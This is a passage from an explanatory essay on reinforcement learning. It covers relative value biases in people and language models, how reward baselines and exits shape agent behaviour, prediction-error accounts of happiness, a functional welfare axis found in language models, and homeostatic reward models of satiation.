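Suppose a person learns about two pairs of slot machines. In the first pair, machine A pays 7.5 points on average and B pays 2.5. In the second, C pays 0.75 and D pays 0.25. A person who rescales the payouts within each pair learns that A and C are good and B and D are bad, and finds both pairs equally easy to learn. If an experimenter then offers a choice between B and C, the person may take C, although B pays more than three times as much.

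*Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023) tested 561 people in several countries. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The participants chose the better option about 80 per cent of the time, whether the options differed by 5 points on average or by 0.5. A learner with an unscaled signal should choose correctly less often when the difference is smaller.

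*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023) reports mistakes in comparing options learned in different contexts. Its 75 participants chose correctly 73 per cent of the time while learning and 65 per cent of the time in a later test that mixed options from different pairs. When the test set the better option from a losing pair against the worse option from a winning pair, they picked the one with the higher average only 40 per cent of the time, which is below chance. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) similarly report in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* that rescaling helps people learn but makes some of their preferences irrational.

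The effect varies in strength. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* (2022), about 65 per cent of participants preferred the same one of two equally valuable options on their first choice, apparently because of what each had appeared with during learning. Over four repeated choices, the preference was no longer statistically significant.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reports six experiments in which people valued options from narrow and wide ranges similarly, despite large differences in their rewards, and favours rescaling as the explanation. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes instead that people keep the original scale but give themselves an extra reward for picking the better option. Both models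 fitted the second paper's data adequately. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) points to a third possibility, that people keep choosing the better option of each pair because they chose it repeatedly while learning.

All three explanations predict that a person will favour the best option from one setting over a better option from another. People with this bias keep choosing what used to be the best available, which is almost the opposite of always wanting more.

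### Language models

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same kind of test to chatbots. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) extended it to four models and five tasks in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*. The models first chose between lettered slot machines that always appeared in the same groups, and each new prompt listed all the earlier payouts. In the second part of each task, they chose between machines from different groups and got no feedback.

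In half of the 1,200 runs, the prompt also stated how the payouts in each round compared. These comparisons raised accuracy in the first part from 75 to 82 per cent and lowered it in the second from 77 to 73 per cent, much as explicit comparison does in people. One test offered a choice between a machine that paid 18 dollars on average and had been the better of its pair, and one that paid 21 dollars and had been the worse. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, chose the 21-dollar machine in 1 of 57 runs. With comparisons in the prompt, the other three models chose the 18-dollar machine far more often than one that paid 33 dollars.

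Limited memory cannot explain these mistakes, because the models had the payouts in front of them and could have averaged them. Training on human feedback is not the cause either, or at least not the only one. Gemma-7b, which had no such training, chose the option that had done better in its own pair 61 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 91 per cent with comparisons. A perfect chooser would have done so 62.5 per cent of the time.

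Hayes and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2024 on models that developers have long since replaced, and they told the models to answer without explaining why. In the earlier study, the bias almost disappeared when researchers prompted the models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing. Newer models that reason before they answer may therefore show less of this bias.

A language model can also behave like a person for different reasons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models' overall choices resembled people's, but resulted from giving too much weight to the most recent outcomes.

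*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model on two options, X and Y, that gave rewards equally often. The models almost always tried X first, and an early reward tended to keep them there. On the least random setting, Gemini chose X 61 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. A spread that wide means that many runs stuck to one option almost throughout. People split their choices evenly, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The models showed no sign of habituating to an option that had rewarded them.

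The reward itself may matter less to such agents than these experiments suggest. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave six models records of their earlier attempts at a task, with the reward for each. The models improved as the records accumulated, but they improved almost as much when the researchers flipped, randomised or removed the rewards, even if the prompt told the models to reason about them. A model that hardly uses the reward in its prompt cannot get used to it the way Dubey and colleagues' agents do.

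## Does it matter whether a signal registers relief or a positive state?

Prediction errors compare each outcome with a baseline, so they don't measure how good the outcome was in itself. One might conclude that such a signal can register only that things have become less bad. On this view, an agent that learned from it would never pursue anything good, only *relief*, the reward of something negative lessening.

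This conclusion combines a claim about behaviour, that the agent acts as if it is trying to escape a bad state, with a claim about experience, that the agent can feel at most relief, if it feels anything at all.

The way prediction error is calculated gives a reason to doubt that the signal registers only relief. A robot that expects to lose 5 points and loses 3 has an error of +2. So does a robot that expects to gain 3 points and gains 5. Because the error is the same in both cases, it can't be used to distinguish relief from delight.

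### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a programmer adds the same number d to every reward in an endless task. Each state then gains d now, γd one step later, γ²d after that and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − γ). Every value moves by this amount, and once the agent has learned the new values, its prediction errors are what they were before:

(r + d) + γ[V(s′) + d/(1 − γ)] − [V(s) + d/(1 − γ)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

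The robot earned 1 point per step at its dock and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, staying was worth 10 and a one-step detour was worth 9. If the programmer subtracts 2 from every reward, the robot receives −1 per step at the dock and −2 elsewhere. Both returns fall by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so staying is worth −10 and the detour −11. The robot still stays at the dock, although every reward it will ever receive is now negative. For the same reason, reward centering, which subtracts the average reward, does not change which behavior is best in endless tasks.

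The constant can still affect how an agent explores while it is learning, as it did for Dubey and colleagues' comparison-only agents, but that effect disappears once its value estimates stop changing.

### An exit

The result changes if the agent can end the task. Suppose a robot has 20 steps left and an exit is 5 steps away. Every step inside gives the same reward, whether the robot walks or waits, and nothing follows the exit. Without discounting, the returns are:

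| Reward per step | Return from staying | Return from leaving | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −20 | −5 | Leaves at once |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| +1 | 20 | 5 | Stays to the end |

If a programmer adds 2 to every reward inside the building, a robot that used to head straight for the door never leaves. The sign of the reward now matters because the programmer changed the rewards inside and left the exit at zero. If the robot instead received x points per step after leaving, for the 15 steps that remained, staying would beat leaving by 15 × (reward per step − x). With x = −2, a robot that loses 1 point per step inside would stay there. The zero point in this example is therefore whatever the agent gets after ending the task, and adding 2 to that as well would not change the robot's behaviour.

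So an agent can act to escape something bad, but that agent stops, while the robot with positive rewards carries on until the time limit. A designer who wants an agent to finish might prefer negative rewards, although these can also make it leave before the work is done. For example, if a robot loses 1 point per step, and cleaning the flat takes 12 steps, earns 6 points and ends the task, the robot gets −6 for cleaning. It gets −5 for walking out, so leaving scores higher.

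### Imitation and time limits

Programmers have run into this problem by accident in *adversarial imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert without knowing the expert's reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and the program turns D into a reward. Two common formulas for this are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice between them can matter more than anything the discriminator has learned.

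In the smallest example, the expert walks from a first square to a second and then to the goal. Suppose an agent turns back once on the way, so that it walks from the first square to the second twice. The step back earns about 0 because the expert never takes it. The agent earns 0.30 each time it moves from the first square to the second, and 0.48 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, its return is 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly, so it gains by delaying its arrival at the goal.

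Kostrikov and colleagues also trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, using a discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score because it collected more reward the longer the robot stayed upright. The same reward formula failed completely when a robot arm had to touch a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

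*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*, and recommends a formula that can give rewards of either sign. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such a formula was not enough in their tests. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early. To fix this, they had the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. In the exit example, this means estimating x from what the expert does instead of assuming it is zero.

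Time limits in training cause a related mistake. Programmers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again somewhere new. If the program treats this timeout as a real ending, it counts the future after the last step as zero, which makes good situations seem much worse than they are and bad ones much better. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the correct value of every state is 100, but the last step before a timeout pushes the estimate towards 1. With a reward of −1 per step, the correct value is −100, but the last step pushes the estimate towards −1.

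In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues corrected this by including the estimated value of the last state whenever an episode timed out. Their Hopper agent, trained in episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

In tasks with a real deadline, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one example, an agent can wait for nothing or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but each later step in the trap loses one. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment, so that the episode ends before the losses begin. Similarly, Hopper agents that could see the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, when falling would no longer lose them any future reward. An agent without this information, trained without discounting, learned to stand still and collect the bonus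 for not having fallen.

An agent can also learn to stop early because continuing would teach it little, whether its rewards are positive or negative. In *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), agents use their value estimates and learning signals to decide which training episodes look unproductive, and abandon them. This made learning more efficient on two standard sets of simulated control tasks.

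### Why a good average makes rest expensive

An agent with no exit can still rest, and here the baseline does affect behaviour. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled a rat that chooses both what to do and how quickly to do it. Acting fast takes energy, while acting slowly uses up time in which the rat could have been earning something else. If an action takes τ (tau) seconds, the effort costs C/τ, where C depends on the action, and the lost time costs R × τ, where R is the average reward per second. The total cost is lowest when

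τ = √(C/R)

With C = 4, it is best to take 2 seconds over the action when the average is 1 point per second, and 1 second when the average is 4 points per second.

The formula applies to every action, including those that earn no food. A food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat, which raises R, so the rat should also groom faster to get back to the lever. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry animals do everything faster. They propose that the background level of dopamine, rather than its brief bursts, signals R.

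The simulation imitated rats with damaged dopamine systems by lowering R by 60 per cent. By the formula, each lever press should then take about 58 per cent longer. The simulated rats pressed less, as real ones do, most visibly when a pellet required 16 presses. When one press was enough, the rats spent most of the session eating, which hid the slower pressing.

This is the nearest thing so far to a rising baseline that drives an agent on. But R rises when rewards are plentiful, so the agent hurries because it would lose a lot of reward by being slow, not because it is trying to escape from anything. In the model, an increase in R speeds the rat up only if it comes from rewards that the rat would miss by being slow. Suppose the rat receives an extra d points per second whatever it does. Its average rises by d, but it also collects d during every second it spends on an action, so the two cancel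 and the best speed stays the same.

Real brains may not fully separate the two kinds of reward. *Safety out of control* points out that the brain could get R by averaging its prediction errors. These would include errors caused by signals of food the animal did nothing to earn, so free rewards might speed the animal up too.

It may seem odd that errors, which vanish when the agent predicts everything correctly, could average out to the reward rate. Over a long run, the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s) is

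average reward − (1 − γ) × average value

With γ = 1, the second term disappears and the errors average to the reward. With γ = 0.9, the robot at the dock has an average reward of 1 and an average value of 10, so the errors average to 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0. Whether the errors preserve the level of reward therefore depends on the discount factor. Niv and colleagues doubt that dopamine's background level is just an average of its bursts, partly because a rat that becomes hungry should speed up before it has eaten anything.

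Evidence on dopamine's role is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when their recent average reward was higher. The link was stronger in people who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested healthy people on two tasks that required effort and found that manipulating dopamine changed how vigorously they responded, independently of the cost of lost time. That result challenges the idea that dopamine carries R, though the cost of lost time could still influence how fast people act.

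*Some Work and Some Play* (Niyogi, Shizgal and Dayan, 2014) extended the idea to rest. Its model describes an animal that works for a set time to earn a reward, then decides how long to rest before starting again. Rest has its own value, which the animal weighs against the average reward it gives up. Suppose that after τ minutes of rest, a further minute is worth 10/(1 + τ) points. An animal that averages 5 points per minute overall should go back to work after 1 minute, while one that averages 1 point per minute should rest for 9 minutes.

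Animals that get large rewards for working therefore take very short breaks, and those that get small rewards take long ones. If every minute of leisure were worth the same, an animal that always made the best choice would either work all the time or rest all the time. The researchers developed this approach for rats pressing a lever for electrical brain stimulation, a reward that does not satiate, and their model leaves out fatigue. An agent can therefore rest regularly while still maximising reward, even without satiation or fatigue.

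### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that an agent's happiness at any moment is its prediction error. They asked only which quantity should be called happiness, not whether the agent is conscious, so their definition doesn't settle what an agent might feel.

Daswani and Leike wanted a measure of happiness that keeps its sign when a programmer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to them. The measure should also depend only on information the agent has, allow comparisons between agents, and fit what people report about their own happiness. Reward fails the first test, because adding 100 to every reward would make any agent "happy" without changing its problem. The prediction error passes once the agent has adjusted its value estimates to the new rewards. Comparing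 agents is harder, but they suggest that one agent can estimate another's happiness by applying its own expectations to what happens to the other, as people do when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

They divide the error into a *payout*, which is how much the reward exceeds the expected reward, and *good news*, which is how much the agent's outlook has improved. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink and then hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that the passenger is unhappy overall. Similarly, an agent can be unhappy while its rewards rise if each reward is a sign of worse to come.

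"A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents" defines happiness as prediction error and shows that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero. If a coin toss pays 10 points or nothing, an agent that knows the odds expects 5, so its errors are +5 and −5 and cancel on average. To stay happy on average, an agent would have to keep underestimating the rewards it will get.

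They also show that some agents are unhappy on average even after they have learned everything. *Q-learning*, a common method, estimates the value of acting perfectly, even while the agent makes random moves to explore. Suppose the robot at the dock has learned that staying is worth 10, but its program makes it step off a tenth of the time. Each such step gives an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so its average error at the dock is −0.1. A method that includes the random moves in its estimates would give an average error of zero.

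Daswani and Leike distinguish happiness from *pleasure* and treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure. By their account, a robot that fully expects its point at the dock has pleasure without happiness. This differs from relief, which would require something bad to have eased. Their definition of happiness therefore need not support the relief-only reading, even though it leaves a well-informed agent with nothing to be happy about.

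Their argument against using reward is also weaker for agents that can leave. They write that adding a constant to the rewards does not change the problem "in any relevant way", which is correct for the endless tasks they consider. But when an agent can leave, the constant can reverse what it does, as with the two robots near the exit, where one heads for the door and the other stays as long as it can. If both robots predict their rewards perfectly, their prediction errors are zero, so by this definition they are equally happy despite behaving in opposite ways.

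### Where zero might be

A simple alternative, calling an agent's state good if its reward is above zero and bad if it is below, depends on where programmers set zero. A robot might protect an injured leg and call for help. If its programmer added 1,000 to every reward in an endless task, including the rewards for being injured, the robot would still do both. If experience depends on how a system uses its signals, there is reason to doubt that the addition would turn the robot's pain into pleasure.

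The exit gives a less arbitrary zero, because it depends on whether the agent would rather continue or stop. *AI Wellbeing*, a study of language models, uses this kind of evidence and reports that a zero point separates experiences that are good for a model from bad ones, which models try to end when they can. Several ways of measuring this zero point agree more closely in larger models. The study measures behaviour and says that current systems are not necessarily conscious. As the exit example showed, whether an agent would rather stop also depends on what it expects afterwards, just as a person may leave a good party to catch the last train home.

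In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin looks for the answer in how a state functions within the whole system. He suggests that a candidate for a *valenced* experience, one that feels good or bad, must pick out something current or imagined, such as an action or a stimulus, and motivate a response that treats it as good or bad. Such responses include continuing or stopping an action, and approaching or withdrawing from an object. He also suggests, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking instead of causing action directly.

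The timing of rewards is a problem for any theory that locates feeling in the training signal. In ordinary training, a network processes its input and produces an output before a program uses the reward to change the network's weights. The reward has no effect on how the network processed that input, so it could not have made the input feel good or bad. A later reward could still cause valenced states by changing how the network handles future inputs. Some networks also receive past rewards as part of their input and can use them directly. A network can also evaluate positions in a board game without receiving any reward while it plays. On Butlin's account, then, knowing that developers measured a training signal from a baseline does little to show whether the trained system's states are positive, negative or only relative.

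### Moods and painful legs

People can report how they feel, so studies of people can test whether feelings follow prediction errors. In a 2014 smartphone study by Rutledge and colleagues, 18,420 people each made 30 choices between a sure reward and a gamble, and rated their happiness every two or three choices. Their ratings rose after positive prediction errors and fell after negative ones. In later work, a drug that raised dopamine strengthened this effect, according to *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*.

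Researchers still use the equation from this line of work. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives it as

happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

For each earlier round j, CR is a sure reward the person took, EV is the average payout of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the prediction error when the gamble paid out. The parameter γ measures how slowly these effects fade. With γ = 0.5, an error counts for an eighth as much after three further rounds. The term w₀ is the person's baseline mood.

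In this equation, happiness depends on w₀ and the other two sums as well as on prediction errors. A person who has met no surprises returns to a baseline that may be high or low. The study of depressive symptoms treats w₀ as a sort of set point for happiness, separate from the errors that raise and lower mood.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition of happiness against Rutledge and colleagues' data. The correlation with reported happiness averaged 0.56 for their prediction-error model, 0.60 for Rutledge and colleagues' equation, and 0.59 for a model that adds up rewards. They call the result inconclusive because the average reward in the task was close to zero, which made prediction errors and rewards almost equal.

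Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tested whether mood follows learning or reward. In their task, the size of a prize was unrelated to the chance of winning it, so only the surprise at winning or losing helped people learn which option was better. Happiness followed that surprise, and the size of the prize had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that moment-to-moment mood in such games tracks learning. However, the study measured changes in mood over minutes, in games with small stakes, so it cannot show that people feel nothing about how their lives are going in general.

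Pain is a harder test because it can stay at the same level for a long time. In *Opponent appetitive-aversive neural processes underlie predictive learning of pain relief*, Seymour, O'Doherty and colleagues (2005) put capsaicin, which makes chilli peppers hot, on the left legs of 19 volunteers. This made the skin sensitive to heat, so a warm plate could cause lasting pain without damaging the skin. They aimed for a pain level of 6 out of 10. After one picture, the temperature dropped half the time, stopping the pain completely for a while. After another, it rose half the time, and after a third, it did not change.

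The researchers scanned the volunteers' brains and calculated prediction errors relative to the average level of pain, counting relief as a reward. Activity in the amygdala and midbrain followed these errors, as other studies had found with ordinary rewards. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex followed the same errors with the sign reversed. In a separate test, 14 people preferred the relief picture to the neutral one, and the neutral one to the picture that came before more pain. Only four of them could say how the pictures and the temperature changes were related.

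Relief can therefore work as a reward. The volunteers called it pleasant, more so than the same cooling on untreated skin. But they also rated the constant background pain as painful although it was predictable, which is hard to explain if only prediction errors feel good or bad. The two opposite signals in separate brain areas also suggest that the brain does more than compare everything on a single scale whose zero point can move, although this kind of scan cannot show which signal, if either, produces the feeling.

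*The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* reports two experiments in which volunteers learned how to stop a continuing pain. Error signals appeared in the dorsal putamen, a region deep in the brain. When the volunteers were unsure how to get relief and had more to learn, another brain area also reduced the pain. Learning about relief therefore changed how much the pain hurt, which would not be expected if good and bad were registered on a fixed scale.

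Theories in which animals act to reduce unmet needs also treat reward as relief. The pain studies show that relief can train behaviour, but they give no reason to think that every reward is relief.

### A good–bad axis in language models

*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) looked inside language models for something like a scale from bad to good. The researchers wanted a reward with no prior meaning, so they built a text maze in which emoji with no obvious good or bad associations stood for three types of tile. One type gave −10 points, one gave +20 and the third, the ordinary path, gave −0.1. Each run lasted exactly 15 steps, and any tile the model had visited turned into a −10 tile, so the model could not collect points by going back and forth.

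The researchers trained ten model versions, nine from the Qwen3 family and one of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. Most learned by reinforcement, and the others by copying good routes. The researchers then recorded the models' internal activity during 5,000 runs that ended on each type of tile. For each of the two important tiles, they subtracted the average activity for the other tiles from the average for that tile. The result is a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's activity.

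After the maze training, the reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their similarity, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated, ranged from −0.95 to −0.84 across models. Before training, it was only −0.23 to −0.13, so the models did not yet represent the two kinds of tile as opposites.

The researchers then added the trained vectors to models' activity during unrelated tasks. Adding the punishment vector made the models describe their feelings more negatively, refuse more requests and give less credit to their own answers, whether or not the answers were correct. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also had these effects in models that had never seen the maze. So the axis already existed, and training moved the two tiles to opposite ends of it. Han and colleagues call it a *functional welfare axis*, with functional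 welfare meaning how well a system is meeting its goals, as reflected in its behaviour.

The axis also affected whether a model could stop. In one example, the researchers subtracted the reward vector from a model that was working out how much dog food five dogs needed in a week. The model calculated the correct answer, 147 kilograms, then doubted it, got 147 again and still doubted it. The reward vector made the marker that ends a text more likely. Negative rewards made the robot in the exit example stop sooner, but pushing this model towards the negative end of the axis kept it going after it had finished the task. An observer therefore cannot predict from a negative state alone whether an agent will stop.

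Reward and punishment vectors could point in opposite directions even if a model registered only relief. Suppose a model represented only "bad" and "not bad", scoring the punished tile −1 and the other two tiles 0. Subtracting the average of the other two tiles from each tile's score would give a punishment vector of −1 − 0 = −1 and a reward vector of 0 − (−0.5) = +0.5. The vectors would be opposed even though the model represented nothing as positive. In another comparison, Han and colleagues left both the rewarded and the punished tile out of the average they subtracted, and the vectors were still opposed. A model that represented only "bad" and "not bad" would have a reward vector of zero in that comparison, so the models they tested seem to represent the rewarded tile as better than the ordinary path, not just as free of punishment.

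The order of the scores still doesn't show where zero is, because −3, −2 and −1 have the same order as −1, 0 and 1. The models wrote positively about themselves when the researchers added the reward vector, but they learned to write about feelings from human text, so their writing may not show that the state was positive.

Most of the models learned through a form of GRPO that compares each run's score with the average for its group, so their training signal was always relative. They still ended up with the rewarded tile on one side of the ordinary path and the punished tile on the other. Evidently, a signal measured from a baseline can train a system to distinguish better than neutral from worse than neutral. Reward may not be necessary, since models that only copied good routes showed much the same pattern.

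Han and colleagues considered whether the axis might represent something simpler, such as sentiment or confidence. Directions that represented positive and negative sentiment did not make models doubt their arithmetic in the same way, so sentiment alone is an unlikely explanation. Confidence is harder to rule out. When a model was similarly confident in its answers, its position on the axis still differed between correct and incorrect ones. This suggests that the axis tracks more than confidence, though confidence may be part of what it tracks. The researchers used a single maze and only one model outside the Qwen family. They do not claim that the models experience any welfare, good or bad.

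## Can needs that fill up give an agent a stopping point?

Food stops being rewarding to an animal that has eaten enough. Homeostatic reinforcement learning models this by rewarding an agent for bringing its needs closer to a target level. The name comes from *homeostasis*, the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) set out the form of the theory that later researchers have built on. Each need has a *set point*, its ideal level. The *drive* is a single number that measures how far all the needs are from their set points, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

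### A meal with an end

Suppose an agent's only need is hunger, h, which starts at 3, and its drive is h². Each unit of food lowers h by 1, and a negative h means the agent has overeaten.

| Unit of food | Need before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2 | 9 → 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 | 4 → 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 → −1 | 0 → 1 | −1 |

The agent gains from three units and stops there because a fourth would lose it a point. As with the robot that earned points for charging, fading prediction errors do not cause it to stop.

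Portion size affects reward in the same way. A single portion of 3 units earns 9 points, a portion of 5 earns 5, a portion of 6 earns nothing, and a portion of 7 loses 7 points. Earlier models calculated reward by multiplying the amount of food by the agent's hunger before the meal, so a bigger portion always earned more.

The same curve makes the agent avoid risk. One unit for certain gives 5 points, while a coin toss between two units and none gives 8 or 0, an average of 4. One unmet need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the drive is the square root of the sum of the needs' fourth powers, it equals h² when hunger is the only unmet need. But when thirst also stands at 3, the first unit of food gives 2.9 points instead of 5. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to hungry animals losing interest in sex.

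They model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for each unit. With a bonus of 2, the first four units give rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth gives −1, so the agent stops one unit past its set point. It stops because each unit past the set point carries a larger penalty than the one before. If the drive rose linearly, with a penalty of 1 for each unit past the set point, the same bonus would keep the agent eating forever. A need therefore limits an agent only if the penalty for excess grows larger than whatever else the agent gains by continuing.

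### Why discounting matters

Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem is that an agent which maximises this reward also minimises its discounted deviations from the set point. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the return is

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

This is the same telescoping sum as for the cleaning robot's fixed scale, except that lower values are now better, so the best policy minimizes the discounted sum of later drives. Keramati and Gutkin prove the formula for paths that end at the set point, but it also holds for endless tasks if the drive is bounded.

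The theorem fails without discounting. Suppose the agent with a need of 3 can either eat three units now or wait until its need is 10 and then eat ten. Eating now gives a reward of 9. Waiting gives −91, because the drive rises from 9 to 100, and the late meal gives 100, so the total is also 9. With γ = 0.9, the late meal is worth only 90 at the start, so the total for waiting is −1 and the agent eats now.

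Drive also can't fall below zero, so the agent's return can never exceed its starting drive, D₀, however long it lives. An agent that collects dust for points has no such limit unless its world runs out of dust.

In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents started 30 units from the set point, with no information about which states were good, and could raise or lower their internal state by one unit per trial. One agent stayed within 40 units of the set point for a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. On average the agents reached the set point, but each one kept hovering around it because some of its choices were still random.

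### Needs that grow back

Most needs return after they are met. Suppose a robot's need for charge, h, grows by 1 for every hour it waits. A trip to the dock takes an hour and 4 points of effort, and brings the need back to 0. With a drive of h² and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that starts fully charged does best by waiting until the need reaches 3, so it is idle for three hours out of every four. Its discounted losses are then 11.9 points, compared with 13.7 if it leaves at a need of 2 and 12.2 if it leaves at 4. If the trip took only 1 point of effort, the robot would do best by leaving at a need of 2.

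The robot rests but never stops permanently, and it will still be making the same trip to recharge next year. It doesn't need ever larger charges to make the trip worthwhile.

An exit worth 0 points would change this, as it did for the robot that lost a point at every step. A fully charged robot would lose 11.9 points on average by carrying on, so it would leave at once. A designer who wants such a robot to rest and then carry on has to withhold the exit or penalize leaving.

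An agent whose current needs are met may also have a reason to work if it can foresee a future need. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a warning signal. Over eight days the animals' temperature fell less and less, and when the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent likewise learned to warm itself at the signal, while its temperature was still ideal, because this reduced the later drop. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) adds that an agent may move one need away from its set point to restore another, as the body does when it runs a fever to fight an infection.

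Their review also lists versions of the theory that go beyond small tables of states. Researchers have trained homeostatic agents that receive camera images, control their bodies with continuous movements, or learn in continuous time, and one group has run the method on a real robot. In some simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach resources. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over long periods. This work shows that agents can learn complex behaviour from needs, but the review argues for the theory, which Gutkin helped to invent, more than it tests whether agents stop when they should.

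### When a full agent keeps working

A reward that falls to zero at the set point stops an agent only if the values the agent acts on change too. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan compare two ways of valuing an action. *Caching* looks up a stored number that summarizes how well the action has turned out before. *Tree search* works out step by step where the action leads, and what the outcome is worth now.

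Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever and then enter a food tray, where it finds a pellet worth 1 point. With γ = 0.9, the stored value is 1 for entering the tray and 0.9 for pressing the lever. An experimenter then feeds the rat until another pellet is worth nothing. Tree search immediately gives the lever a value of 0, because pressing it leads to a pellet the rat doesn't want. The lever's stored value is still 0.9, and it falls slowly even if the rat keeps earning pellets. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first unwanted pellet lowers only the tray's value. The lever's value falls to 0.68 on the second trial and 0.45 on the third.

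Psychologists use this difference to find out how an animal chooses. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food less attractive by feeding the rats beforehand or pairing the food with illness. They then offer the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn its new value during the test. Daw and colleagues report that moderately trained rats press much less in the test, while extensively trained rats press about as often as if the food had kept its value. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this discovery to Adams and describes a long series of replications.

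Feeding is the more relevant treatment here because it fills the need instead of making the food unappealing. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* used it with 13 rats that pressed a lever for sugar water or grain pellets. The lever's arrival marked the start of each trial. After one training session, rats that had filled up on the reward they pressed for pressed less than rats that had filled up on something else. This difference quickly disappeared with further training.

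Daw and colleagues propose that the brain runs both tree search and caching and follows the one with the less uncertain estimate. Early on, that is tree search, because it makes better use of limited experience. After long training it is caching, because the stored values have become reliable and caching avoids the errors that build up over a long calculation. This also fits two exceptions. Extensively trained rats still respond to the food's value when they have two actions for two different foods, which gives them less experience with each. They also seem to stay sensitive to it when entering the food tray, which is one step from the food and so easy to calculate, though the evidence for this is weaker.

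Experiments on brain damage support the idea of two systems. When researchers cut off dopamine to part of the striatum, deep in the brain, rats kept adjusting to the food's value even after long training. After damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, however, even moderately trained rats pressed for food they did not want.

But long training does not always produce such habits. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice kept pressing a lever for a reward that had lost its value, but adjusted how often they licked and checked for it. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that several teams have failed to reproduce the effect of long training in people, and suggests that some apparent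 habits in those studies came from not devaluing the reward properly.

It is uncertain how often an animal keeps working for something it no longer needs. In a program, the design determines whether this happens. If the stored values do not depend on the need, filling the need cannot change what the agent does until it has learned from further rewards that are lower than it predicted.

### Making values depend on the need

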